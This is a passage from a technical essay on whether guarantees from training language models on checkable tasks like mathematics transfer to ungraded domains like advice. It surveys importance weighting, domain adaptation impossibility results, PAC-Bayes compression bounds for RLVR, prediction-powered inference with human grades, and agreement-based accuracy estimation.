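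Covariate shift holds easily in these examples because the two domains share no questions. One could even say it holds for competition problems and advice. The answer key doesn't cover resignations, but a combined rule could use the key for the problems and the outcome after a year for the requests for advice. No question falls under both parts, so nothing contradicts the rule, but it gives no information about advice. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues similarly point out that when there are far more possible questions than sampled ones, as in realistic samples, the same question rarely appears in both samples, and any pattern of answers is then consistent with covariate shift.

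### Weighting the source questions

When the domains do share questions, covariate shift becomes useful through importance weighting. According to Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking Importance Weighting for Transfer Learning*, classical methods of transfer typically rely on it. The idea is to count a source question more heavily if it is commoner in the target. Let $p_S(x)$ and $p_T(x)$ be the probabilities of question $x$ in the source and the target. The weight is the density ratio

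$$w(x)=\frac{p_T(x)}{p_S(x)}.$$

Let $\ell(x)$ be the model's expected loss on that question. The weighted source error is then

$$\mathbb E_{x\sim D_S}[w(x)\,\ell(x)]=\sum_x p_S(x)\,\frac{p_T(x)}{p_S(x)}\,\ell(x)=\sum_x p_T(x)\,\ell(x)=\varepsilon_T.$$

The source probabilities cancel, leaving exactly the target error. The cancellation requires overlap, since computing the weight of a target question that never occurs in the source would mean dividing by zero. The last step requires covariate shift, because $\ell(x)$ must be the same loss in both domains.

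Suppose a source of mathematics problems is 90% algebra and 10% geometry, and the target is half of each. A model gets 2% of the algebra wrong and 20% of the geometry. Its source error is 3.8%. Each algebra problem gets a weight of 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56, and each geometry problem a weight of 0.5/0.1, or 5. The weighted error is

$$0.9\times0.56\times0.02+0.1\times5\times0.2\approx0.11,$$

which is also what the model would score on the target. No one had to grade a target problem to find this out.

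Weighting makes the estimate vary more from one sample to the next, because a few heavily weighted questions account for most of it. In the table, the model and the target stay the same while geometry becomes rarer in the source. The standard error is the typical distance between the estimate and the true 11%.

| Geometry in the source | Weight of a geometry problem | Standard error with 1,000 source problems | Graded target problems with the same precision |
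|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5 | 2.2 points | 198 |
| 1% | 50 | 7.1 points | 20 |
| 0.1% | 500 | 22 points | 2 |

With geometry at 0.1%, there is a 37% chance that a sample of 1,000 contains no geometry. The estimate would then be about 1%, and the examiner could not tell from the sample's scores that anything was wrong. In general, the variance of a single weighted loss is at most $\mathbb E_{D_S}[w^2]$, the second moment of the weights, which is 2.8 in the top row and 250 in the bottom one. In *Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting*, Cortes, Mansour and Mohri (2010) proved learning guarantees for weights that can be arbitrarily large, provided this second moment is bounded. They also pointed out simple cases where weighting fails.

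A cruder bound avoids the weights. Let $C$ be the smallest value of $p_S(x)/p_T(x)$ over all questions in the target. Ben-David (2012), in *Theoretical Analysis of Domain Adaptation*, notes that under covariate shift

$$\varepsilon_T(h)\le\frac{\varepsilon_S(h)}{C}$$

for every model, because no question is more than $1/C$ times as common in the target as in the source. With 10% geometry, $C$ is 0.2 and the bound is 19%, which is correct and of some use. With 1% geometry, $C$ is 0.02 and the bound is 109%, which is vacuous.

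For competition problems and advice, $C$ is 0. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) describes this lack of coverage as typical of modern problems with high-dimensional inputs. A developer could create some overlap by adding requests for advice to the source, but each would need a trusted grade, so the developer would still need graded answers from the target.

A change of scoring rule is a separate problem, which no choice of weights can correct. Suppose the source did contain plenty of requests for advice, but a program had graded the replies by checking that each made a recommendation in under 300 words. Weighting would then give an accurate estimate of how often the model breaks that rule on the target requests. That estimate could be 1% even if most of the advice was bad.

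### When reweighting does harm

Developers also use weights during training, and this can do harm, as the mailboxes with the bank alerts show. That case is based on two examples in which Ben-David, Luu and colleagues tested the reweighting method of Mansour and colleagues, which chooses weights to reduce the differences between the source and target samples that models in the class can detect.

Ordinary training picks the filter with the smallest source error. This is the filter that blocks everything above the low scores, which has 1% error, compared with 2% for letting everything through. Reweighting moves nearly all the weight to the bank alerts, because only they resemble the new user's messages. The bank alerts are legitimate, so training now picks the filter that lets everything through.

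| New user's messages | Error after ordinary training | Error after reweighting |
|---|---|---|
| All legitimate | 100% | 0% |
| All spam | 0% | 100% |

The data are the same in both rows, so a developer can't use them to decide whether to reweight. A developer could favor the top row by assuming that the right answer changes smoothly from question to question, so that messages with nearly equal scores are usually of the same kind. This is often sensible, but it is an extra assumption about the target's right answers that covariate shift does not include.

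### How much ungraded data would be enough

Even when the domains overlap well, the samples may have to be enormous. Ben-David and Urner (2012), in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, made assumptions that look generous. Covariate shift holds, no target question is more than twice as common in the target as in the source, and the class contains only two models, one that always answers 0 and one that always answers 1. One of these two is perfect on the target. Let $|X|$ be the number of possible questions. If someone wants an error of at most $\varepsilon$ with probability at least $1-\delta$, where $\varepsilon+\delta<1/2$, no procedure succeeds in every such case when the total number of graded source and ungraded target questions is below

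$$\sqrt{(1-2(\varepsilon+\delta))\,|X|}.$$

To see where the square root comes from, suppose the source is spread evenly over all the questions, and the right answer is 1 for a random half of them and 0 for the other half. The target is spread evenly over one of the halves. To find out which half, a learner needs a target question that also occurs in the graded source sample, where it can look up the answer. Such overlaps are rare until the samples reach roughly the square root of the number of questions, for the same reason that about 23 people are enough for a likely shared birthday. With a trillion possible questions and $\varepsilon=\delta=0.1$, the theorem requires about 775,000 samples. For messages of 20 words from a vocabulary of 1,000, it requires nearly $10^{30}$. Redko and colleagues observe that one graded target question would have been enough.

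Even if similar questions have similar answers, a guarantee can still require a very large number of samples. Redko and colleagues report a version of the theorem for questions described by $d$ numbers between 0 and 1, where the right answers to two questions differ by at most $L$ times the distance between the questions. In this version, $(L+1)^d$ replaces the factor $|X|$. For $L=2$ and 50 numbers per question, the requirement is about 650 billion samples. It could be far smaller if realistic questions vary in only a few of those numbers, but someone would have to show that they do.

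Ben-David and Urner also describe more hopeful settings, where samples not much larger than the lower bound are enough and most of them can be ungraded target questions, which are usually easy to collect. Ungraded target questions can also be indispensable when a model is too simple to get everything right. If a mail filter has to make mistakes on either newsletters or receipts, only the new user's mail can show which mistakes would matter. But all of these methods connect target questions to graded source questions that are the same or similar, and no competition problem resembles a request about resigning.

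### Making the domains look alike inside a network

Perhaps the neighbours exist in the network's internal representations. A problem about expected winnings and a question about an uncertain job offer share no sentences, but a network might represent both as a choice under risk. Researchers train networks to represent two domains alike in the hope of creating such matches. But alignment can pair up the wrong questions. In Zhao and colleagues' example on the number line, aligning two domains turned a perfect model into one whose errors on the two domains sum to 1.

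They also prove that alignment must fail whenever the right answers occur in different proportions in the two domains. Suppose the right answer is 1 for 50% of the yes-or-no competition problems (the source) but for only 10% of the requests for advice (the target). If the network's internal representations have the same distribution in both domains, it must answer 1 at the same rate $r$ in both. Its source error is then at least $|r-0.5|$ and its target error at least $|r-0.1|$, so the two errors sum to at least 0.4 whatever $r$ is. Reducing the error on mathematics below 0.4 therefore raises the minimum possible error on advice.

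Their Theorem 4.3 covers imperfect alignment as well. Let $d_{JS}$ be the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never overlap. Write $Y$ for the right answers and $Z$ for the internal representations. If the answers are at least as far apart as the representations, then

$$\varepsilon_S+\varepsilon_T\ge\tfrac12\big(d_{JS}(Y_S,Y_T)-d_{JS}(Z_S,Z_T)\big)^2.$$

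For the proportions above and perfect alignment, this bound is only 0.07, which is looser than the direct count. It still applies when the two domains have separate networks, provided both feed the same final classifier. Zhao and colleagues think it explains the declining accuracy in their digit experiments, since the collections contained the ten digits in different proportions. Matching the proportions would remove this obstacle but would not be enough, because they already match in the number-line example.

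### What a pretrained model could add

The learner in these theorems starts with a hypothesis class and two samples, whereas a language model has already trained on a huge amount of text before it sees a competition problem in later training. That text includes people's accounts of leaving jobs and what happened next. If people in the resign world write about resigning differently than people in the stay world do, the text is evidence about the target grades, and the two-worlds argument no longer applies as it stands. This seems to me the best reply to the impossibility theorems, and it may largely explain why models give sensible advice at all. To prove a guarantee, however, one has to state this information as a premise that excludes some of the bad worlds or makes them unlikely.

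One way to write such a premise is as odds. Dong, Liu and Mao (2025), in *On the Hardness of Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, replace the worst case with a probability distribution over combinations of source, target and labelling function, because they consider worst-case analysis too pessimistic about hard but rare cases. The best learner updates this distribution on the data and gives each question its most probable answer. Its expected error is

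$$1-\mathbb E_{x\sim D_T}\max_y \rho(y\mid x),$$

where $\rho(y\mid x)$ is the updated probability that $y$ is the right answer to $x$. If the stay world has probability $p$ and the resign world $1-p$, this comes to $\min(p,1-p)$. Competition problems leave $p$ unchanged because they are equally likely in both worlds. Text can change it. If the worlds start out equally likely and the text is 19 times as probable in the stay world, $p$ rises to 0.95 and the expected error falls from 0.5 to 0.05.

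That 0.05 is an average of no error in one world and total error in the other, and it is only as reliable as the figure of 19. Justifying that figure would require a model of how people come to write about their jobs. If people whose resignations went well are much more likely to write about them, cheerful accounts of resigning would be common in both worlds and would barely change the odds.

A premise can also connect the two domains by limiting which rules are possible. Dong and colleagues give an example with points on a circle, where the right answer depends on which side of a line through the centre a point lies. The source is one quarter of the circle. If the target is the opposite quarter, every target point lies directly across from a source point and must have the opposite answer, so the best learner makes no errors even though the domains share no points. If the target is a neighbouring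 quarter, the line may cut through it without touching the source, and the best possible error averages 0.125. So the domains need not overlap if the possible rules are restricted enough. For language models, the equivalent claim would be that right answers in mathematics and in advice depend on some common structure, and that mathematics data determine it. The claim would have to be precise enough that one could work out which answers about resigning follow from which answers about mathematics.

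A weaker claim would concern only the models that training can produce. Dong and colleagues discuss a condition of this sort, the transfer exponent $\gamma$, which requires a constant $C_\gamma$ such that

$$\varepsilon_T(h)^{\gamma}\le C_\gamma\,\varepsilon_S(h)$$

for every model in the class. With a source error of 5% and $C_\gamma=2$, the target error is at most 10% if $\gamma=1$ and at most 32% if $\gamma=2$. The reckless adviser from the previous section, if it solves every competition problem, has a source error of 0 and a target error of 1, so no constant works while it remains in the class. Pretraining may well make such a model very unlikely, but a proof would need an upper limit on how unlikely, derived from the training procedure.

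Finally, grading many other domains, such as code, chemistry and law, would not by itself establish how mathematics relates to advice. Hanneke and Kpotufe (2020), in *A No-Free-Lunch Theorem for MultiTask Learning*, observe that most bounds for learning from many related tasks improve with the number of samples per task but often not with the number of tasks. An assumption about how the domains were chosen would help. If an examiner drew 100 domains at random from some population and measured a fixed model's error on each, Hoeffding's inequality would show with 95% confidence that the model's average error over the whole population was at most about 12 percentage points above the measured average. That bound would apply to the average across domains, not to advice in particular. Developers also do not draw domains at random. They train and test on mathematics and code because the answers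 are easy to check, which is not true of advice.

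## Bounds calculated for trained language models, and what target grades add

Researchers have recently made much more progress on guarantees within a single domain than on guarantees across domains, because they don't have to show that mathematics is connected to anything else. Zhu and colleagues calculated bounds on the error of language models trained with RLVR, the first non-vacuous bounds for models with billions of parameters. They also extended their theorem to new domains, provided someone can grade replies there.

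### Charging for the length of an update

Hoeffding's inequality can bound a model's error from the model's own training questions only if it covers every model that training could have produced. It can cover them all if each gets a share of $\delta$, the acceptable chance of failure. Dividing $\delta$ equally works for 1,000 candidates but not for a neural network, which has far too many possible settings.

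PAC-Bayes compression bounds give larger shares of $\delta$ to models with shorter descriptions. (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", and "Bayes" refers to a prior, a weight given to each model before anyone sees the data.) Suppose a code describes each model as a string of bits, and no string is the beginning of another. If each model with a $C$-bit description gets the weight $2^{-C}$, the weights sum to at most 1. Giving a model the share $\delta 2^{-C}$ replaces $\ln(1/\delta)$ under the square root with $\ln(1/\delta)+C\ln 2$, so one extra bit loosens the bound as much as halving $\delta$ does.

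The description only has to cover the update, which is the change that RLVR made to the weights, because the developer already has the base model (the model before RLVR). An update with a short description cannot store the answers to hundreds of thousands of problems, so if the model now solves them, it has probably learned something that also works on new problems.

### Turning random text into a fixed function

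A language model can answer the same question differently each time, which complicates the proof. The proof requires a source of randomness that all the candidate models share, but a model's replies normally depend on its own probabilities. Zhu and colleagues solve this with the Gumbel-max trick. At each step, a model gives a score to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Ordinary sampling converts the scores to probabilities and draws a token. The trick instead adds an independent random number from the Gumbel distribution to each score and chooses the token with the highest total. This selects each token with exactly the same probability as ordinary sampling.

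Suppose a model would write "stay" with probability 0.7 and "resign" with probability 0.3. Its scores could be the logarithms of these probabilities, −0.36 and −1.20. Adding the random numbers 0.1 and 1.5 gives totals of −0.26 and 0.30, so the model writes "resign". Over many draws, it does so 30% of the time. The random numbers don't depend on the model, so one can imagine drawing them all before training. Then the question and the random numbers determine what each model would reply.

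Theorem 1 then follows from using Hoeffding's inequality twice, for the draw of the questions and for the draw of the replies. Take $m$ training questions, $n$ replies to each and scores from 0 to 1. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every update $h$ with a $C$-bit description satisfies

$$\text{err}(h)\le\widehat{\text{err}}(h)+\Big(1+\frac{1}{\sqrt n}\Big)\sqrt{\frac{C\ln 2+2\ln C+\ln(2/\delta)}{2m}}.$$

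The hat marks the average error on the training questions, and $2\ln C$ pays for marking where the description ends. With 10,000 questions, many replies to each and 95% confidence, the allowance depends almost entirely on the size of the update:

| Size of the update | Allowance added to the error |
|---|---|
| 100 bits | 0.06 |
| 8,000 bits | 0.53 |
| 10 million bits | 18.6 (vacuous) |

Ten million bits is about 1.25 megabytes, which is small for an update to a language model. The allowance shrinks slowly as questions are added. Reducing it to 0.1 takes about 280,000 questions for an 8,000-bit update and about 350 million for a ten-million-bit update.

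### Training with a very small update

The developer therefore needs to improve a model a lot while changing it very little. The theorem's penalty depends only on the final update, not on how the developer found it, so Zhu and colleagues used a larger update to find a smaller one. They first trained a teacher with ordinary RLVR, using LoRA, which leaves the original weights alone and trains small matrices added to them. A student then started from the same four-billion-parameter base model, Qwen3.5-4B. It wrote its own replies and learned from the probabilities that the teacher gave to each token.

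The student could change only 3,984 numbers, 16 at each of 249 places in the network. Zhu and colleagues rounded each number to one of five values and compressed the list. The compressed lists took between 3,426 and 7,987 bits, less than a kilobyte. They also counted four bits for the choice of how many rounding levels to use, because they had tried ten options and kept the one that gave the tightest bound.

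The students kept 84–97% of their teachers' accuracy. Training the small updates with RLVR instead of a teacher lowered the bounds by 15% on average. Standard LoRA updates to the same base model gave vacuous bounds at every level of rounding.

They did this in four domains. The mathematics questions range from high school to olympiad level, and the programming tasks come with tests. The general-knowledge set combines examinations and exercises in medicine, law, logic and other subjects. In the text-to-SQL set, the model must turn a request in ordinary language into a database query, and it can try out up to five queries along the way. The last column of the table comes from their formula. It includes 2.2 points because they graded 64 replies to each of 4,096 randomly chosen training questions instead of using the whole collection.

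| Domain | Training questions | Update (bits) | Allowance (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 456,285 | 7,726 | 10.9 |
| Programming | 504,885 | 3,426 | 7.7 |
| General knowledge | 438,908 | 3,710 | 8.3 |
| Text-to-SQL | 2,544,390 | 7,987 | 6.0 |

The guaranteed accuracies were 6–11 points below those of the trained students and 9–51 points above those of the base model. So the training must have taught the students something that works on new questions of the same kind. These guarantees are an achievement for a theory whose bounds for neural networks have mostly been vacuous.

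Someone who only wants a guarantee would still do better with an ordinary test on new questions. A run of 200 training steps with 64 questions per step uses at most 12,800 of the 456,285 mathematics questions, so a developer could set aside a few thousand for testing. With 4,096 unused questions and 64 replies to each, the allowance would be 2.4 points instead of 10.9. The compression bound is more useful for explaining why the training generalises.

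It also relies on an assumption that outsiders can't easily check. The theorem adds nothing to the bound for the base model, so that model must not depend on the training questions. The mathematics questions come from a collection published in 2024, and Qwen3.5 appeared in February 2026. If its developers had already trained it on some of those questions, the bound would not strictly hold. Zhu and colleagues add that the models people use are often far larger than theirs, and that nobody has shown that such small updates would be enough for those larger models.

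The general-knowledge domain includes medicine and law, but it doesn't test advice. Every question has a reference answer, and a program checks for a match. A bound on medical exam questions therefore doesn't apply to replies to a worried patient who has left out some symptoms.

### The extension to new domains

For a different target domain, Zhu and colleagues prove a separate bound, Theorem 2. The developer must choose the model without using the target sample, which consists of $m'$ questions with $n'$ graded replies to each. Then, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

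$$\text{err}_T(h)\le\widehat{\text{err}}_T(h)+\Big(1+\frac{1}{\sqrt{n'}}\Big)\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2m'}}.$$

The right-hand side depends only on the target sample and the chosen level of confidence. It doesn't include the source error, the size of the update, or any measure of distance between the domains. The description length drops out because the model is already fixed when the target questions arrive, so the inequality no longer has to cover every model that training could have produced. The formula would be the same for a model trained on poetry, or for the base model with no further training.

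Theorem 2 is therefore a fresh test of the model in the new domain, and no part of the guarantee carries over from the source domain. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds fail when the domain changes unless labelled data from the new domain are available.

Their appendix applies the theorem to all twelve ways of training on one of the four domains and testing on another. None of the twelve bounds was vacuous, and nine exceeded the base model's accuracy in the new domain. Training on mathematics helped most, improving on the base model in all three other domains. On general knowledge, its guaranteed accuracy was 25.9 points above the base model's. The worst result came from training on database queries and testing on mathematics, where the guaranteed accuracy was 4.0 points below the base model's. Part of that shortfall is the allowance, which is 2.4 points for 4,096 questions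 with 64 replies each. No model trained on another domain had a guaranteed accuracy above 13% on database queries.

Zhu and colleagues conclude that training on mathematics gives models broadly useful representations. Their results support the claim that it improves performance beyond mathematics, at least for one base model and four domains where answers can be checked. But nobody could have calculated the sizes of the gains from the mathematics scores, so a checker had to grade replies in each new domain to find them.

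### What a sample of graded advice buys

A grader doesn't have to be a program. If trusted people score replies to requests for advice from 0 to 1, Hoeffding's inequality applies to those scores just as it does to mathematics. The margin for one reply to each request, at the one-sided 95% level, is $\sqrt{\ln 20/(2m)}$:

| Graded replies | Margin |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.12 |
| 600 | 0.05 |
| 1,000 | 0.04 |
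| 15,000 | 0.01 |

If the average score is 0.75, the examiner can guarantee an error of at most 0.37 with 100 grades and 0.29 with 1,000. At ten minutes per reply, 1,000 grades would take one person about a month of full-time work, which is feasible for a developer. Those grades give a better guarantee than any number of competition problems can.

More detailed guarantees require more grades. If the examiner wants a margin of 0.05 for each of ten kinds of request, such as health, debt and careers, with 95% confidence in all ten at once, they need about 1,060 grades for each kind. Rare disasters are also hard to rule out. If none of 1,000 replies is disastrous, the examiner can conclude only that the rate is below about 0.3%, which would still allow about 3,000 disasters in a million conversations.

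The figures assume that the sampled requests are a random selection of those the model will receive, but people's requests change with the economy, the season and what they have heard the model is good at. If a tenth of later requests are of a kind missing from the sample, the true error could be as much as 0.1 higher than the guarantee allows, however many replies the examiner graded. The figures also assume that the model stays the same. In ordinary classification, a correct label can be used to score any model, but a grade for a piece of advice applies only to that reply, so a new version of the model needs new grades for its different replies.

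The inequality also assumes the grades are correct. If graders score replies 0.1 too high on average, perhaps because they like confident prose, the guarantee will be off by 0.1, and collecting more grades won't correct it. Random disagreement between graders does less harm if the examiner picks a different person at random for each reply, because the average then estimates the average grade the whole population of graders would give. If the same five people grade everything, the guarantee applies only to their opinions. *EuroExec* (2026), which used human evaluators to assess models on executive decision tasks, acknowledges that another batch of evaluators would have produced different numbers, and that testing newer models gets harder once the original experts are no longer available.

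Scoring by later outcomes avoids some of these problems but delays the guarantee. If the grade for a resignation depends on how the following year goes, the guarantee comes a year late, and by then the developer has probably replaced the model.

### Combining a few trusted grades with many cheap ones

Another language model can score replies at very little cost, but its scores may be biased. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, showed how to use such scores without trusting them. The examiner collects trusted grades $r_i$ for $m$ replies and has the cheap judge $f$ score those replies as well as a much larger number $M$ of ungraded ones. The estimate of the average grade is

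$$\hat\theta=\frac1M\sum_{j=1}^{M}f(\tilde x_j,\tilde y_j)+\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^{m}\big(r_i-f(x_i,y_i)\big),$$

where the tilde marks the requests and replies without trusted grades. The first average is the judge's opinion of the large sample. The second estimates the judge's bias and removes it.

Suppose a judge gives 10,000 replies an average score of 0.80. On 200 other replies, the judge's scores average 0.79 and the trusted grades average 0.68. The judge's scores are therefore too high by about 0.11, and subtracting this from 0.80 gives an estimate of 0.69 for the average trusted grade on the 10,000 replies. The method is unbiased however bad the judge is, provided that the two sets of requests come from the same distribution and the judge's training data excludes the trusted grades. A better judge makes the estimate more precise.

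A poor judge can make the combined estimate less precise than one from the trusted grades alone. If the judge's scores vary as much as people's grades do, this happens when the correlation between them is below 0.5. *PPI++* (2023) solves this by multiplying the judge's scores by a weight $\kappa$ in both averages. It calculates the weight from the data, so a useless judge gets a weight near 0.

In *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026) used the weighted version to compare machine translation systems, and intended it for other tasks without checkable answers too. When ungraded replies are plentiful, the best weight reduces the number of human grades needed by a fraction equal to the squared correlation between the judge's scores and people's. A correlation of 0.6 therefore saves 36% of the grades, and a correlation of 0.3 saves 9%. A judge whose scores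 are negatively correlated with people's can also help, because the weight can be negative.

Using a language model to judge conversations may not save many human labels. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) used OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to judge pairs of chatbot replies, to estimate how often one model beats others. GPT-5.2 agreed with 68.34% of the human preferences. If people and GPT-5.2 each choose either side about half the time, that agreement corresponds to a correlation of 0.37 and saves about 13% of the human labels. The same estimator has also been used where language models stand in for survey respondents, for example in *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (2025).

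The savings also come with a weaker kind of guarantee. Hoeffding's inequality uses only the range of the scores, and the difference between two scores has twice the range of one, so the inequality can't show any saving. The usual intervals instead use a normal approximation, which may be poor when there are few grades. For this case, Gao and colleagues offer a test that avoids the approximation but assumes the differences in scores are symmetric about their mean.

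Most versions of the method also require the examiner to choose which requests to grade without using earlier results, so the examiner can't collect more grades wherever a model has started to look weak. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) extends the method to rankings in which earlier human preferences determine which models people compare next.

A developer could safely use training on checkable tasks here, by training the judge on mathematics and code in the hope that it becomes better at assessing advice. If it doesn't, the judge's scores will correlate poorly with the trusted grades, and the interval will be about as wide as it would have been without the judge.

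### When source data reduce the number of target grades needed

So far, the target grades have been used only to test a finished model. They can also help train one, and several theorems describe how source data could then reduce the number of target grades needed. Most of these results concern models that output a label or a number, where one correct answer can be used to score every candidate model. The theorems' requirements would be harder to meet for written advice.

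Ben-David and colleagues studied training that minimises a weighted mix of the two errors, $\alpha\hat\varepsilon_T+(1-\alpha)\hat\varepsilon_S$. With $m_T$ target grades, $m_S$ source grades and a class of VC dimension $d$, the trained model's target error exceeds that of the best model in the class by at most roughly

$$2\sqrt{d\Big(\frac{\alpha^2}{m_T}+\frac{(1-\alpha)^2}{m_S}\Big)}+2(1-\alpha)A,$$

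leaving out constants and logarithms. Here $A$ is half the $\mathcal H\Delta\mathcal H$-divergence plus the joint error $\lambda$. More weight on the source reduces the first term when source grades are plentiful, but increases the second.

With more than $d/A^2$ target grades, it is best to ignore the source, even if it is infinitely large. In the experiments with product reviews, $d$ was 1,601 and a typical $A$ was 0.715, so the threshold was about 3,130 reviews. For mathematics and advice, the careful and reckless advisers make $A$ at least 1. The bound is then at least 2 whenever minimising it puts any weight on the source, so using mathematics can improve the bound only where it remains vacuous.

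A developer would need to show that $A$ is much smaller for the models that training produces. That again requires limiting how much those models disagree over advice and estimating $\lambda$ from target grades.

A more hopeful idea is that many tasks use the same underlying features. Tripuraneni, Jordan and Jin (2020), in *On the Theory of Transfer Learning*, suppose that each task first applies a shared representation to the input and then a simple function of its own. A developer learns the representation from $t$ source tasks with $n$ graded examples each, then learns only the simple function from $m$ target grades. The excess error on the new task is of order

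$$\frac1\nu\sqrt{\frac{C(\mathcal H)+t\,C(\mathcal F)}{nt}}+\sqrt{\frac{C(\mathcal F)}{m}},$$

where $C(\mathcal H)$ and $C(\mathcal F)$ measure the complexity of the possible representations and of the simple functions. With enough source data the first term becomes negligible. If the inputs have 10,000 features and the tasks depend on only ten combinations of them, a simple yes-or-no classifier needs about a thousandth as many target grades as it would from scratch.

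The number $\nu$ measures the diversity of the source tasks. It is large if any flaw in the representation that would matter for the new task also causes errors on the source tasks. Suppose the source tasks are algebra, geometry and programming, which all depend on quantities and logical structure, and the new task is giving good advice, which also depends on noticing what the user has left unsaid. A representation that discards this information can then do as well on the source tasks as one that keeps it. In the extreme case $\nu$ is 0 and the bound is infinite.

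Tripuraneni and colleagues also assume that the true representation belongs to the class the developer searches, and that inputs have the same distribution in every task. The second assumption is easy to check for mathematics and advice, and it is false. Diversity is harder to assess, because it requires knowing which features good advice depends on. Target grades could provide evidence about those features, but this would probably take more grades than the theorem was supposed to require.

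*On the Value of Target Data in Transfer Learning* (Hanneke and Kpotufe, 2020) calculates how many target grades a source sample is worth. It uses the transfer exponent $\gamma$ from the previous section (there called $\rho$), but applies it to excess error, meaning error above that of the best model in the class. If the answers are equally noisy in both domains, $m_S$ source grades are worth about $m_S^{1/\gamma}$ target grades. A million graded mathematics problems would then be worth about a million grades on advice if $\gamma=1$, a thousand if $\gamma=2$ and ten if $\gamma=6$. The paper proves that no procedure can improve on this rate in general, except by constant and logarithmic factors.

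Source grades are worth more target grades when they are less noisy. This favours mathematics, because an answer key is far more consistent than people's opinions of advice. In the most favourable case the formula allows, the exponent doubles, so a million problems would be worth a million target grades even at $\gamma=2$.

Nobody knows $\gamma$ for mathematics and advice, and if the class includes the reckless adviser, the mathematics doesn't help. But their main procedure doesn't require knowing $\gamma$. It keeps only the models that do nearly as well on the target sample as the best one, then chooses from these the model with the lowest source error. A modest number of graded requests would eliminate the reckless adviser. The result is never much worse than using the target grades alone, and it is better if the source is informative.

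Hanneke and Kpotufe also give a procedure for deciding which grades to buy. It spends growing amounts on source and target grades, and stops relying on target grades if all the models that do well on the source give nearly the same answers to a large set of ungraded target requests. The careful and reckless advisers would never pass this check, however many competition problems they solved. The check assumes that the best model for the source is also the best for the target, which can't be confirmed with ungraded requests. Hanneke and Kpotufe describe their procedures as theoretical.

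The analysis above leaves out pretraining on general text, which may matter more for advice than any amount of training on mathematics. In *Provable Target Sample Complexity Improvements as Pre-Trained Models Scale*, Fukuchi, Hataya and Matsui (2026) ask when more pretraining data reduce the number of target examples a task needs. They divide a pretrained model into an early part that extracts features and a late part that turns them into an output. They call the target task "caulkable" if inserting a small trainable adapter between the two parts brings the model close to the right answers.

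If the late part is smooth enough, the squared error with $m$ target examples shrinks roughly like $m^{-2s/(2s+1)}$, where $s$ is larger for simpler adapters. Ignoring constants and logarithms, reaching a squared error of 0.01 takes about 10,000 examples with $s=\tfrac12$ and about 320 with $s=2$. So if a larger pretraining sample allows the developer to use a simpler adapter, the developer needs fewer target grades. In a small experiment with clip-art images, a network with 68 million parameters did best with a one-layer adapter, while a similar network with 26 million needed a deeper one. A second experiment, which added vision to a small language model, gave a consistent result.

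The theorem covers models that predict a single number for each input, so it would fit a model that grades advice better than one that writes it. A developer could test caulkability by training an adapter on some target grades and measuring its error on others, but would learn the saving only after paying for the grades. Fukuchi and colleagues leave open how to pretrain a caulkable model.

A test on separate grades requires none of these assumptions about how the domains are related. A developer who can obtain 1,000 grades could use half for training, combined with mathematics in whatever way looks promising, and the other half to test the finished model's replies. The margin from 500 grades is 5.5 points, and it holds even if the mathematics contributed nothing.

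## Estimating target accuracy from unlabelled questions

Grading advice takes people's time, but ungraded requests are easy to collect because users send them all day. Researchers have found several ways to judge a classifier's target accuracy from graded source questions and ungraded target questions. Most of these methods give an estimate, which is not a guarantee because it can be too high or too low.

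### Agreement between models

*Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) compared the source and target accuracy of many image classifiers and found that the two often rise together along a nearly straight line. Once the line is known, a new model's target accuracy can be estimated from its source accuracy. But fitting the line requires graded target answers from several models.

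Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, found a way to draw it without grades. Anyone can check whether two classifiers give the same answer without knowing the right one. When the accuracies of neural networks lie on a line, the rates at which pairs of them agree lie on almost the same line:

$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{Acc}_T(h))=a\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{Acc}_S(h))+b,\qquad \Phi^{-1}(\text{Agr}_T(h,h'))=a\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{Agr}_S(h,h'))+b.$$

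Acc is the proportion of questions a model answers correctly, and Agr is the proportion on which two models give the same answer. The probit $\Phi^{-1}$, the inverse of the normal distribution function, stretches the scale near 0 and 1 and makes the points fall closer to a line. A developer measures the agreement of every pair of models on both domains, fits $a$ and $b$ to those figures, and applies the line to each model's source accuracy to estimate its target accuracy.

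In an invented example, a company has several networks that sort customers' letters by topic, and it wants to estimate how accurately they would sort emails without labelling any emails. One pair of networks gives the same answer for 90% of letters and 80% of emails, and another pair for 80% of letters and 70% of emails. The probits are 1.28 and 0.84 for the first pair and 0.84 and 0.52 for the second, so $a$ is 0.72 and $b$ is −0.08. A network that sorts 95% of letters correctly has a probit of 1.64. The line converts this to 1.10, which corresponds to an accuracy of about 86.5% on emails.

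A more elaborate version, ALine-D, also uses the model's own agreement with the others. The two equations above imply that, for each pair,

$$\tfrac12\big[\Phi^{-1}(\text{Acc}_T(h))+\Phi^{-1}(\text{Acc}_T(h'))\big]=\Phi^{-1}(\text{Agr}_T)+a\Big(\tfrac12\big[\Phi^{-1}(\text{Acc}_S(h))+\Phi^{-1}(\text{Acc}_S(h'))\big]-\Phi^{-1}(\text{Agr}_S)\Big).$$

Everything on the right is measurable without target grades. With three or more models there are enough equations to solve for each target accuracy.

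Baek and colleagues tested this on image collections, using at least 150 models for most of them. Where the linear relationship held, ALine-D's estimates were off by between 0.3 and 3.9 percentage points on average. The models can also be snapshots of a single network taken during training, which gave average errors of 2.2 and 3.6 points on two collections.

The linear relationship between source and target accuracy is weak on Camelyon17, a set of tissue images from different hospitals. Models with the same source accuracy vary widely on the target, so a straight line explains only 26% of the variation in accuracy, and ALine-D's average error rises to 5.5 points. A line through the agreement rates explains only 23% of their variation, so a developer could have detected the problem without any labels. This check is the method's best feature, but it relies on an observed pattern that Baek and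 colleagues don't claim always holds.

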